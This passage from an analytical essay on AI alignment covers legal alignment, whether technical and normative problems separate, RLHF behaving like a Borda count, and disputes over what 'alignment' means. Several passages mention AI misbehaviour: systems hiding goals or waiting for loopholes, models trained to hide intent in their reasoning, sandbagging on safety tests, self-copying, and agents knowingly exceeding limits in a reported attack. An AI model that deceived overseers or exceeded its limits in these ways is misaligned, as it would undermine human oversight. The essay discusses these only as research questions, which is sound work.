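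Even a single country's law leaves questions open, such as whether "appropriate advice" includes mentioning the second benefit. A lawyer who looks at the law's purpose might say yes, because the benefit exists to reach people who qualify. One who keeps to the text might say that advice need only answer the question asked. Kolt and colleagues reply that every set of rules in ordinary language has this problem, and that law at least has methods for dealing with it. Their reply is fair, but the methods can give different answers, so choosing a method partly means choosing the outcome. Kolt and colleagues accept that a system needs other guidance where the law doesn't settle a question.

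Legislators also wrote most laws with people in mind. Many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a program. Legislators also usually expect imperfect enforcement. If tenants must report a change of household within seven days, caseworkers may overlook a form that arrives on the eighth, but an assistant could penalise every late form. An action that is harmless when one person does it may also cause damage when a million agents do it at once. Kolt and colleagues think these problems will require technical work and possibly changes to the law.

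A capable system might also obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, for instance by finding unnoticed loopholes. Kolt and colleagues want systems to learn accepted legal reasoning, and perhaps to treat law as a standard for their own conduct instead of a set of penalties to avoid. Machine-learning research is needed to distinguish a system that accepts the law from one that is waiting for a loophole, which is the problem of hidden goals again.

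### Lawyers, and engineers who can read law

Kolt and colleagues leave testing and technically improving AI systems mainly to technical researchers, and designing institutions mainly to governance and legal researchers, though they expect the best work to come from collaboration. *Copyright-Bench* suggests that testing needs lawyers as well. Two of its three authors work in law faculties. Before they could count violations, they had to establish which photographs were free to use and design tasks in which fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, was not a plausible defence.

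| Task | Who is trained to do it |
|---|---|
| Advise on which country's law applies and how to read an unclear rule | Lawyers |
| Decide which actions count as violations in a test | Lawyers |
| Build the test and find out why an agent failed to check | Engineers who can read law |
| Turn clear rules into code and keep them up to date | Engineers who can read law, with lawyers for disputed cases |
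| Find out whether a system would obey the law unobserved | Machine-learning researchers |
| Design certification, disclosure and incident reporting | Lawyers and governance researchers |

In the housing office, an engineer who can read law would notice that the income limit changes each year and make the assistant check the date of the claim. But if a tenant applied before the limit changed and her son moved in afterwards, the rules may not specify which limit applies, and the engineer should ask a lawyer before writing any code.

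## Whether the technical and normative problems can be separated

An engineer who finds a gap in the benefit rules can ask a lawyer, but engineers can also settle a legal or moral question without noticing it. How often that happens bears on what Gabriel calls the simple thesis, the claim that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like later. He adds that people who accept this thesis sometimes also assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

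If the simple thesis is true, a laboratory can hire machine-learning researchers now to build the steering method, and philosophers, lawyers and voters can choose the target once it works. If it is false, some of the people choosing the target need to be involved while the engineers are still designing the training, because the method they build will partly determine the target.

### The case for separate work

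Alignment methods may be like a car's steering, which works the same way whichever town the driver wants to reach and whose designers don't need to approve of the destination. If so, research on these methods is useful under any target, including targets nobody has thought of yet. Engineers routinely divide up work this way, and if the field had to settle moral philosophy before training any system, it would never train one. Christiano prefers a narrow problem partly because of the same reasoning.

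One thought experiment isolates the technical problem. *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of describing a computer program that would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. Diamond has an exact physical definition, so nobody has to argue about what the goal means. The problem is still extremely hard, even with unlimited computing power, so the difficulty of alignment can't all come from the complexity of human values. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* tells a story in which fairly simple techniques produce an AI that makes diamonds. In this story it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone, because the only question is whether it ends up pursuing diamonds or some stand-in for them.

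So some technical problems remain even when the normative ones are gone. The simple thesis also requires that the solution for diamonds work for fairness or a tenant's rights, which Gabriel doubts.

### Tools that suit some targets better than others

Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning maximises a total reward. Act utilitarianism also maximises a total, since it holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Engineers may therefore find it easier to align a reinforcement learning agent with utilitarianism than with a theory that requires people only to do enough good, or one that forbids certain acts whatever the benefit.

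Suppose the housing assistant earns one point for each household it helps to claim and loses 100 points whenever it shares a tenant's medical details without her consent. If sharing one file would let it help 150 households claim, the assistant shares it. If the engineers raised the penalty to 10,000 points, the assistant would still share one file today to avoid sharing two tomorrow. Someone who thinks the tenant has a right to privacy would object in either case. Engineers can instead impose the rule as a fixed constraint, but Gabriel argues that they must then specify it completely in advance, and that the system will tend to respect it only approximately.

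*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* offers some support. It finds that consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, have thrived in machine learning, while most papers on duties and rights are theoretical. The review cites Gabriel for part of the explanation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Part of the argument is out of date. In 2020 Gabriel could say that theories like Kant's, which require an agent to understand and test reasons, were beyond most existing systems. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, and a developer who trains a model on a written list of principles can replace the list and keep the procedure, which looks a lot like building the method first and loading the values later. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that somebody still has to combine people's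 views to write the list and decide what happens when its principles conflict.

A different version of Gabriel's argument concerns data. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Alignment of Language Agents* that alignment targets differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, which affects what technical approach is feasible. Tenants' clicks cost the housing office almost nothing to record, but an adviser might have to spend an hour with a tenant to learn what she would want if she understood the rules. Suppose the office can afford either 100,000 clicks or 200 such interviews. The clicks may be enough to train a reward model, but the interviews probably aren't, and the engineers would do better to turn them into written guidance. If a team spent two years perfecting reward models while the council chose a target, the council might choose one that needs a different method.

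In *The problem with the word alignment*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer (2024) calls the assumption behind the simple thesis "content indifference". A goal that one training method reaches easily may be very unnatural for another. Early AI systems may also change the economic and political conditions in which people choose the goals for later ones, which is a further reason not to wait. A fully general method, perhaps one that reads goals directly from the brain, is logically possible, as Grietzer concedes, but a laboratory deciding whom to hire this year has to base that decision on the methods it has.

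### How RLHF holds a vote

According to these arguments, a method might favour some targets. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a proof for RLHF. It examines what a reward model learns when its evaluators want different things. The reward model gets no information about who made each choice or why, so it must merge the evaluators' conflicting preferences into a single score for each answer.

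They proved that it ranks the answers by Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. This is the points system from the housing office's vote in another form.

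Training adjusts the scores until the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so answers with higher average win rates must end up with higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Now suppose a tenant asks about her rent support and also qualifies for a second benefit she hasn't mentioned. The company has three draft replies:

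- A answers her question and stops;
- B answers it and adds a sentence about the second benefit;
- C answers it and lists every benefit the city offers.

Sixty per cent of the evaluators like short replies and rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent think silence is the worst option and rank B over C over A.

If the company compares only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40, and training pushes the assistant towards leaving out the second benefit. If it compares all three pairs equally often, B has the highest total win rate. A gets 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, a total of 1.2. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, a total of 1.4. C gets 0.4 against A and 0 against B, a total of 0.4. The assistant now learns to mention the second benefit, even though the evaluators' preferences are the same and C was nobody's first choice.

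Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures shows what happens inside the reward model.

| Comparison | Evaluators who prefer the first, per cent | Reward model's prediction, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 42 |
| A against C | 60 | 78 |
| B against C | 100 | 82 |

The totals are right, since A's two predictions still add up to 1.2, but the individual predictions are wrong. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

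B may well be the better choice, since no evaluator ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people can accept, and critics complain that this makes it favour bland ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where the result seems harder to defend. Three people out of five choose blue as their favourite colour, but red wins the Borda count by seven points to six. Whether a majority's favourite should beat a broadly acceptable compromise is a question for political theory. In the housing example, the company settled that question when it decided whether to include a long-winded draft that nobody ranked first.

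### Small decisions that change the winner

The company may not have decided even that, because a language model writes the drafts and its settings determine how often each kind appears. If A and B are equally common and evaluators compare drafts at random, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the drafts. An engineer who adjusted the settings to get more varied drafts could easily cross that threshold without knowing it existed.

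Several rewordings of C would have much the same effect, because B would beat each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Engineers using it must define how close two answers have to be to count as near-copies. A and B differ by one sentence, so a program that measures text similarity might well treat them as near-copies, but the tenant who needs the second benefit would not.

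Data cleaning can reverse the result. Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the rest as noise. In the example, A then wins both its comparisons outright and comes first. The cleaning has changed the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Evaluators could also work this out themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to like C better than B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and they would get their short replies.

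The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise to answers that nobody has compared, so they won't follow the Borda count exactly, but this doesn't make them more neutral. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a restricted reward model can rank an answer below one that every evaluator likes less.

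Siththaranjan and colleagues also used real comparisons from a public dataset in which some evaluators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on this data and checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts written to elicit harmful answers from chatbots. The rate was 52 per cent after training on the helpfulness data, 4 per cent after training on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent after training on both. The 25 per cent rate resulted from pooling the data, and nobody had chosen it as the right balance between helping and refusing. They then built reward models that output a range of scores for each answer, which makes disagreement visible. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the better version reduced the rate to 13 per cent with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts,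 though an engineer still has to decide how cautious to be.

### Data that rule out a later choice

Even so, the normative problem can sometimes be left until later. If the company kept the individual verdicts, it could wait for the council to choose between the Borda count and Copeland's rule, then train the assistant again using the same comparisons. For some other targets, the comparisons don't contain enough information.

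Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training on users' preferences makes the assistant mention them less. Suppose reading about the grants lowers well-being by one point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 50 points for the rest. Mentioning the grants then raises average well-being by 9.2 points, but 80 per cent of users still prefer the answer that leaves them out, and a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average well-being from such comparisons, no matter how many it uses.

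This complicates Gabriel's point about utilitarianism. The algorithm maximises a total, but the comparisons used in RLHF leave out what a utilitarian would want to add up.

The number of questions each evaluator answers also matters. In simplified models that Halpern and colleagues survey, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what kinds of people the population contains and then pursue any chosen balance between their interests. So a company that asks 10,000 people one question each, perhaps for convenience, may have to collect new data if it later decides to protect whoever loses most.

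### How much of the simple thesis survives

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that modern alignment pipelines "are not value-neutral optimization procedures", because every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. This is right about learning from preferences, but it doesn't apply to all technical work on alignment. The Borda result shows that the two problems sometimes mix, since a technical choice can settle a normative question without anyone noticing. Machine-learning researchers can still do plenty of other work alone.

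Even with RLHF, the trouble arises only when evaluators disagree in certain ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's departures from the average view are random and follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average well-being. When caseworkers check whether a reply uses this year's income limit, most of their disagreements are probably random slips of this kind, but most of their disagreements about whether to mention the second benefit are not.

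| Work | Does it separate from the choice of target? |
|---|---|
| Building an AI with an exact goal, such as making diamonds | Yes |
| Training on problems whose answers a program can check | Yes, once someone has chosen the problems |
| Finding out which goal a training run has produced | Mostly, since researchers need similar tools whatever goal they hoped for |
| Choosing the evaluators and how many questions each answers | No |
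| Choosing which draft answers they compare | No, if evaluators disagree about values |
| Merging the verdicts of people who disagree | No |

If a team is unsure whether a technical step also involves a normative choice, it can replace the step with an equally reasonable technical alternative and check whether the answer to a contested question changes. If the answers stay the same, the engineers can probably continue alone.

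The simple thesis can also be kept as a goal. Gabriel thinks that AI compatible with many different values is worth having, but that developers may have to design for it deliberately. Developers could offer a choice of voting rules, as they already do with other settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the rule more explicit, though it warns that some of this work has appeared only in preprints. One of them, the maximal lottery, picks an answer at random when majority preferences form a cycle, with the odds set so that no other mixture of answers would beat it on average. In the housing example it would always choose A, which beats both of the others. Engineers can build such options without deciding which is fairest, but before they collect the data, they need someone who knows voting theory to tell them which options to build.

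*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* says that separating technical and normative problems is convenient for narrowing a paper's scope but obscures how the two interact. It reports that the field has largely concentrated on reward learning, while normative work is rarer and tends to be too general for a developer to follow. The review's method may explain some of this imbalance, since the search covered only papers classed as computer science, and many on governance were set aside before the full analysis, which one person carried out. If the finding is roughly right, though, researchers have put much of their effort into a part of the technical problem that is least safe to separate from the normative one.

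The review also describes why collaboration is hard. If philosophers and computer scientists never consult each other, the philosophers may produce theories too abstract to build, and the computer scientists may build a faulty version of a theory. People trained in the humanities often struggle to state a moral risk in a form that engineers can use, and engineers can't always explain their own work to them. A voting theorist who told the housing company that the Borda count violates one of Arrow's conditions would probably not change anything. If she said instead that the assistant will start mentioning the second benefit once long lists make up more than a fifth of the drafts, the engineers would know which setting to look at, and the councillors would know they had a decision to make.

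## Why people who argue about disciplines talk past each other

People who use the same word in different senses may miss a misunderstanding that an engineer and a voting theorist with different vocabularies would notice. When one person says that alignment is a job for machine-learning researchers and another replies that it needs sociologists, they may disagree about AI, or they may be using "alignment" for different problems.

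### A test for verbal disputes

A verbal dispute is one that arises only because the parties use a word in different senses. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls such a dispute a mere verbal dispute if the parties care about a subject other than language and nothing crucial to that subject depends on how they use the word. He thinks mere verbal disputes mostly get in the way of understanding.

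A quick way to check whether a dispute is about a word is to ask whether people would still disagree if they agreed on what the word meant. Two people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree about whether Pluto is one. But agreeing on the meaning of "killed" won't settle whether Oswald killed Kennedy, because that argument is about what happened in Dallas.

Chalmers also proposes a more thorough test, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can't, the dispute was verbal. Otherwise they can argue about the disagreement they stated. For example, two philosophers arguing about whether free will is possible in a world where earlier causes determine everything could stop using the phrase "free will". They might then find that they disagree about whether people in such a world deserve blame.

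Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. If a laboratory's staff had a merely verbal dispute about alignment, they could stop arguing about the word and decide which problems to work on.

### How the word got two meanings

"Alignment" has had a broad and a narrow meaning almost from the start. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) traces the term to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob Bensinger picked it up, and Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI far more capable than people. Russell has since said he didn't coin the name, so its exact origin is uncertain.

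MIRI had called its subject "Friendly AI", but people there wanted a more neutral term because "friendly" made it sound as if the only difficulty was giving an AI good values. A 2014 MIRI paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is fairly narrow. Yudkowsky's definition, which he seems to have written in 2015, was much broader and covered all research on how to develop very advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world.

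Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" after Bensinger suggested the term in an email discussion. He took it to mean getting an AI to try to do what people want, but he now thinks he may have misunderstood Bensinger.

After Christiano published his narrow definition in 2018, a critic argued that the broad meaning was older and so had a better claim to the word. The critic also complained that his definition left out urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, and so implied that these problems mattered less. Christiano replied that the broad definition excluded almost nothing. An AI that predicts the world better will probably produce better outcomes, so any company that improved its model's predictions could say it was doing alignment research.

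But Christiano also conceded that he shouldn't have defended the narrow definition by citing the urgency of the problems it left out and the techniques they required, because it was bad to use "a definitional move to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research". The point about techniques had been important to the case for machine-learning expertise. Christiano still thought the problems were different in kind, but he accepted that people should compare their importance directly instead of settling it by definition.

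He later called his own problem "intent alignment". Others use "outcome alignment" for the broader idea that an AI's effects are good. Either can occur without the other. The assistant who bought apples for someone who wanted oranges meant well but got a poor result. If an AI wanted to harm people but was too well guarded to try, its effects would be harmless despite its intentions. The security engineers who guard it are therefore working on outcome alignment but not intent alignment.

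Outcome alignment also has to be distinguished from ordinary engineering, since better engineering often improves outcomes. One proposal is to count research as alignment research if it makes results more desirable at a given level of difficulty, and as capability research if it lets the AI achieve harder things. Teaching the housing assistant to handle longer forms would then be capability research, while stopping it from telling caseworkers what they like to hear would be alignment research.

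### When the word is worth arguing over

People often keep arguing about a word even when they know that they mean different things by it. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word as they think everyone should use it, because something depends on the usage. If nothing depended on how people used "alignment", everyone could say "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" and the argument would end. Plunkett and Sundell discuss whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two sports fans can agree on every fact about the horse and still argue, since "athlete" is a term of honour and might earn Secretariat a place on a list of the greatest.

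Chalmers also acknowledges in *Verbal Disputes* that what to count under a word can be a serious practical question. Attention, jobs and standing depend on what counts as "alignment". A company with an alignment team has to decide which problems the team works on, and a fund for alignment research has to decide who may apply. Jha and colleagues recommend that major conferences divide alignment papers into subareas, with separate reviewers for each. At present, a sociologist's study of chatbot users could go to reviewers who work on hidden goals in AI systems, and they might reject it as off topic.

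Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but does not distinguish between kinds of alignment when it discusses auditing. An official who orders an alignment audit could get either a check for demographic bias or a test of whether the system can copy itself to other computers. These audits need different methods and auditors.

Standing is harder to measure, but it helps explain why people have changed words so often. *Alignment and safety, part one* describes a time when people divided AI safety into "short-term" and "long-term" problems and grouped fairness research with preventing self-driving car crashes. Some people worried about human extinction began to say "alignment" instead. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says the term was invented for the hard technical problem of making an AI system that people can safely trust not to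 act against them. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Dalrymple answers someone who had seen a preference for the word only among people working on extinction risk who came from the rationality community, an online movement interested in better reasoning. When companies began to use "alignment" for making chatbots more helpful, these researchers lost the word that had distinguished their work.

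One response is to replace the word "alignment". *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its "creator/developer/owner/user" intends, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. This applies the method of elimination, and it neatly separates the technical problem from the normative one. But the people in those four roles may intend different things. A housing office that wants fewer claims and a tenant who wants her money could both ask for an "aimable" assistant and still disagree about what it should do. Sometimes the parties have to apply the method again to the replacement words.

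### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha and colleagues' main claim is that different senses of "alignment" can require opposite technical work, so the dispute is not merely verbal. Besides task reliability, they describe two ideals, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. Under social judiciousness, an AI system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. Under takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. This ideal reflects the fear that a very capable system could hide its real objective until people can no longer stop it.

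| Ideal | What one is aligning | To what | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on a task | Developers' intentions | No particular danger, only poor performance |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | A moral or social standard from outside | Either competent or incompetent systems |
| Takeover avoidance | What very powerful future systems optimise for | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | Competent systems with the wrong goals |

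Their first example is reducing hallucination. Someone concerned about misinformation will welcome a model that makes fewer things up. Someone concerned about takeover may object that the model has become more competent and could therefore deceive its overseers more effectively. Chen and colleagues counted hallucination among ten alignment failures, and the automated researchers they tested reduced it, so the same result could count as progress or as a possible danger.

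Jha and colleagues give a similar example. Developers may train a model so that the reasoning it writes out before answering never offends users. This makes the model a more reliable product, but they cite OpenAI research finding that such training can cause a model "to hide its intent". People who read the reasoning to look for hidden goals would then lose some of their evidence.

Another conflict arises because it is easier to check whether a system does what its developers want than whether it avoids everything they don't want. In logic, these amount to the same thing. Let $D(a)$ mean that the system performs the act *a*, and $W(a)$ that its developers want it to. "Every act it performs is wanted" and "it performs no unwanted act" are then equivalent:

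$$D(a) \to W(a) \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad \neg W(a) \to \neg D(a)$$

Developers can run a mathematics test in an afternoon, but they can't list every way a model could go wrong. Jha and colleagues mention OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025 that hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 in a test of questions about people. A developer who looked only at the models' mathematics scores would have missed the increase in hallucinations.

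The evidence for these examples varies in strength. OpenAI measured the hallucination rates, but the claim that reducing hallucination helps a model to scheme is still a conjecture, which Jha and colleagues themselves list as a question for future research. They also ask whether models that better understand their own situation become more likely to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a safety test.

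Jha and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that a single ideal of alignment could cover all these concerns, or that the disagreements are purely about values. They answer that if an intervention serves one ideal and damages another, no single ideal can unify them. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same thing. But the same reasoning would rule out health as a single ideal. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys, yet doctors treat both blood pressure and kidney function as parts of her health. A single ideal of alignment could likewise have parts that sometimes conflict, though anyone who used it would have to say how to balance them.

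They also argue that the disagreement can't be purely about values, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover. On this view, people who prefer another ideal must think a takeover implausible. This is partly right, but someone could believe that a takeover has a 5 per cent chance of happening and still work on present harms, perhaps because nobody knows how to reduce that risk.

A more modest objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering the training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability, and outside evaluations may also serve several ideals. But they reply that evaluators must still choose what to test, and might check for demographic bias when the greater worry is a system that copies itself. This example shows a shortage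 of time and money more than a conflict between ideals, since an evaluator with a larger budget could run both tests.

The last objection is that claims about competing priorities need data on what researchers do. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers must know what the different ideals are before looking for conflicts between them. They add that data on separate research communities can't show whether the communities' aims conflict, which is a fair criticism of the best data so far.

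### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how far AI safety research and AI ethics research have grown apart. In their terms, safety is about robust control, deceptive systems and existential risk, while ethics is about present harms, fairness and accountability. The study measured who writes papers together, although Jha and colleagues describe it as a study of citations. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because a researcher may cite a paper only to dismiss it, which makes citations a poor guide to influence.

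They started with 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to find those about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then analysed the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

The paper's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. This figure appears to count only links between two authors who had each stayed in one field, because the percentages given for safety authors (73.5), ethics authors (68.2) and the whole network fit together exactly on that assumption. If so, it leaves out every link to a "mixed" author, and 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. The separation among single-field authors is still large, since about half of their links would be within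 a field if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

Another measure, which includes longer chains of co-authors, shows a real but modest difference. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

They also warn that the connection depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors account for 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was 52.9 per cent even when the labels were random. Most research networks probably depend on a few prolific people, so we learn little from this about safety and ethics in particular.

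Co-authorship can't show whether people in one field read the other's work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, or whether they mean different things by "alignment". Two researchers may never write a paper together simply because they live in different countries. Every conference in the study is a computing conference, although some attract lawyers and social scientists, so the study would miss a sociologist who publishes only in journals and books. The divide it shows is therefore mostly among people who publish in computer science, and a difference between engineers' and sociologists' training probably doesn't fully explain it.

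### An invented argument, with the word taken out

Suppose a machine-learning researcher from the housing company meets a sociologist who has compared the districts that use the assistant with those that don't. The researcher says the assistant is aligned, because it mentions the second benefit, as the council asked, in 98 out of 100 test conversations. The sociologist says it isn't aligned, because fewer eligible tenants now claim rent support in the districts that use it.

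The researcher answers that the fall in claims isn't an alignment problem, since the office decides how to use the assistant, and that twelve districts are too few to prove misalignment anyway. The sociologist says that an assistant can't be aligned if it saves the council money by discouraging tenants from claiming, even if the council is happy with it. The researcher then says that the alignment problem worth worrying about is whether a much stronger model would deceive its developers and escape their control.

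The table applies the method of elimination to each claim.

| Claim | The claim without "aligned" or "alignment" | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| It is aligned because it mentions the benefit | It does what the council asked in 98 out of 100 tests | Nothing |
| It isn't aligned because claims fell | Fewer eligible tenants claim in the districts that use it | Nothing |
| The fall isn't an alignment problem | The company should leave the fall to the office and work on something else | Priority |
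| Twelve districts can't prove misalignment | The comparison is too small to show that the assistant caused the fall | Method |
| It can't be aligned if it puts tenants off to save money | The company should put tenants' entitlements before the council's savings | Value |
| The real alignment problem is deception | A stronger model could well deceive its developers and escape their control | Fact |

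The first two claims seemed to contradict each other, but both people can accept them once the word is removed. Only that part of the argument was merely verbal. The third claim was partly a metalinguistic negotiation. If the company's alignment team has to deal with whatever people call an alignment problem, calling the fall in claims an alignment problem gives the team more work.

### Fact, priority, value and method

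The largest disagreement of fact is over how likely AI systems are to take control from people, which doesn't depend on how alignment is defined. Jha and colleagues quote Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, who wrote in 2023 that the alignment problem was "ridiculously overblown", and the linguist Emily Bender, who called worries about takeover "nonsense" in 2025. Both remarks came before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents knowingly exceeded their limits. The attack makes it harder to deny that such behaviour can happen, but it doesn't show that a system could keep control against determined opposition.

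People who agree on the probability of an AI takeover can still have different priorities. Suppose two funders both put it at 5 per cent by 2050. One thinks research on current models could halve that probability. The other expects future systems to be so different that this research won't help, and would rather pay for studies of welfare offices. They could narrow their disagreement by checking whether methods that work on today's models still work on the next generation.

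Some critics think that work on takeover does harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It depends partly on the factual assumption that work on takeover and work on present harms compete for the same resources. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. But a specialist in the internals of language models who stopped looking for hidden goals might not study housing offices instead, and could easily move to making models more capable.

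Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. People differ over how to weigh a small chance of enormous future harm against smaller but certain harm now, and over whose interests should come first. Jha and colleagues discuss a subtler case, making models less sycophantic. A model that contradicts its users more often might stop someone from spending months on a pseudoscientific theory, but it would also give the company that trained it more power over what people believe. Two people could agree about the size of both effects and still disagree about whether users should have the right to be wrong.

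Disagreements about method concern what counts as good evidence. Researchers who study present harms often dismiss AI takeover as speculative because no system capable of it exists yet. Jha and colleagues reply that speculation is a matter of degree, because predicting how a chatbot will affect a society also requires theory that goes beyond the data. Engineers complain that a call for "justice" may be right but leave them with nothing to change in the model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. In the invented argument, the researcher trusts 100 test conversations more than evidence from twelve districts, while the sociologist would point out that the tests included no tenants.

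### Whether definitions follow training

So far the argument has been that a definition of alignment determines which disciplines the work needs, but people may also define alignment as a problem that their own training can solve. If they do, they can't use that definition to justify hiring people like themselves.

People may define alignment in ways that suit their own disciplines. Christiano is a computer scientist, and his definition puts computer science at the centre. "Thick alignment" comes from a sociologist, and legal alignment from a group that includes legal scholars. Dönmez and Falenska's review of language technology suggests that methods can even come before aims, since in many papers the available preference data largely determined what counted as desirable behaviour.

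But there are clear exceptions. Irving, a computer scientist, helped write the call for social scientists and has since argued that alignment is largely a human problem. Askell, who trained in philosophy, asked for experimental psychologists. Yudkowsky gave one of the broadest definitions, though his institute worked mostly on mathematics and computer science. Even when someone's definition matches their training, the definition may have come first, because people who already worry about hidden goals may study machine learning for that reason.

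A definition can pick out a real and urgent problem even if someone chose it for a bad reason. A plumber who looks at a damp wall will probably suspect a leaking pipe, and she may be right. But because plumbers are trained to look for leaks, agreement among ten plumbers is weaker evidence of one than agreement between a plumber and a roofer. Similarly, a consensus among machine-learning researchers that alignment is a machine-learning problem would be weak evidence if they would have thought so whether or not it was true.

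Researchers could find out how often training shapes definitions by asking doctoral students, at the start and end of their studies, what they mean by alignment. Suppose 60 per cent of machine-learning students and 20 per cent of sociology students prefer a narrow definition when they finish. If the figures were already 60 and 20 when they started, the students chose the training that suited their views. If both groups started at about 40 per cent, the training probably changed their minds.

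An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could describe the same failures to engineers and sociologists without using the word "alignment" and ask what had gone wrong and who should fix it. They could then teach a random half of each group the other group's methods in a short course, and ask everyone the same questions about new cases. If engineers who had learnt to interview tenants began to see failures in the office as well as in the model, this would suggest that people tend to find the problems they know how to study.

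Funding could have a similar effect without changing what people believe. After AISI's Alignment Fund accepted applications from cognitive scientists, some of them may have started to describe their existing research on human judgement as alignment research. Comparing their project descriptions from before and after the fund opened would help to show whether this happened, especially if their methods had stayed the same. Roytburg and Miller's data can't be used to answer either question, because it classifies authors by the keywords in their papers, not by what each author studied or who paid for the work.
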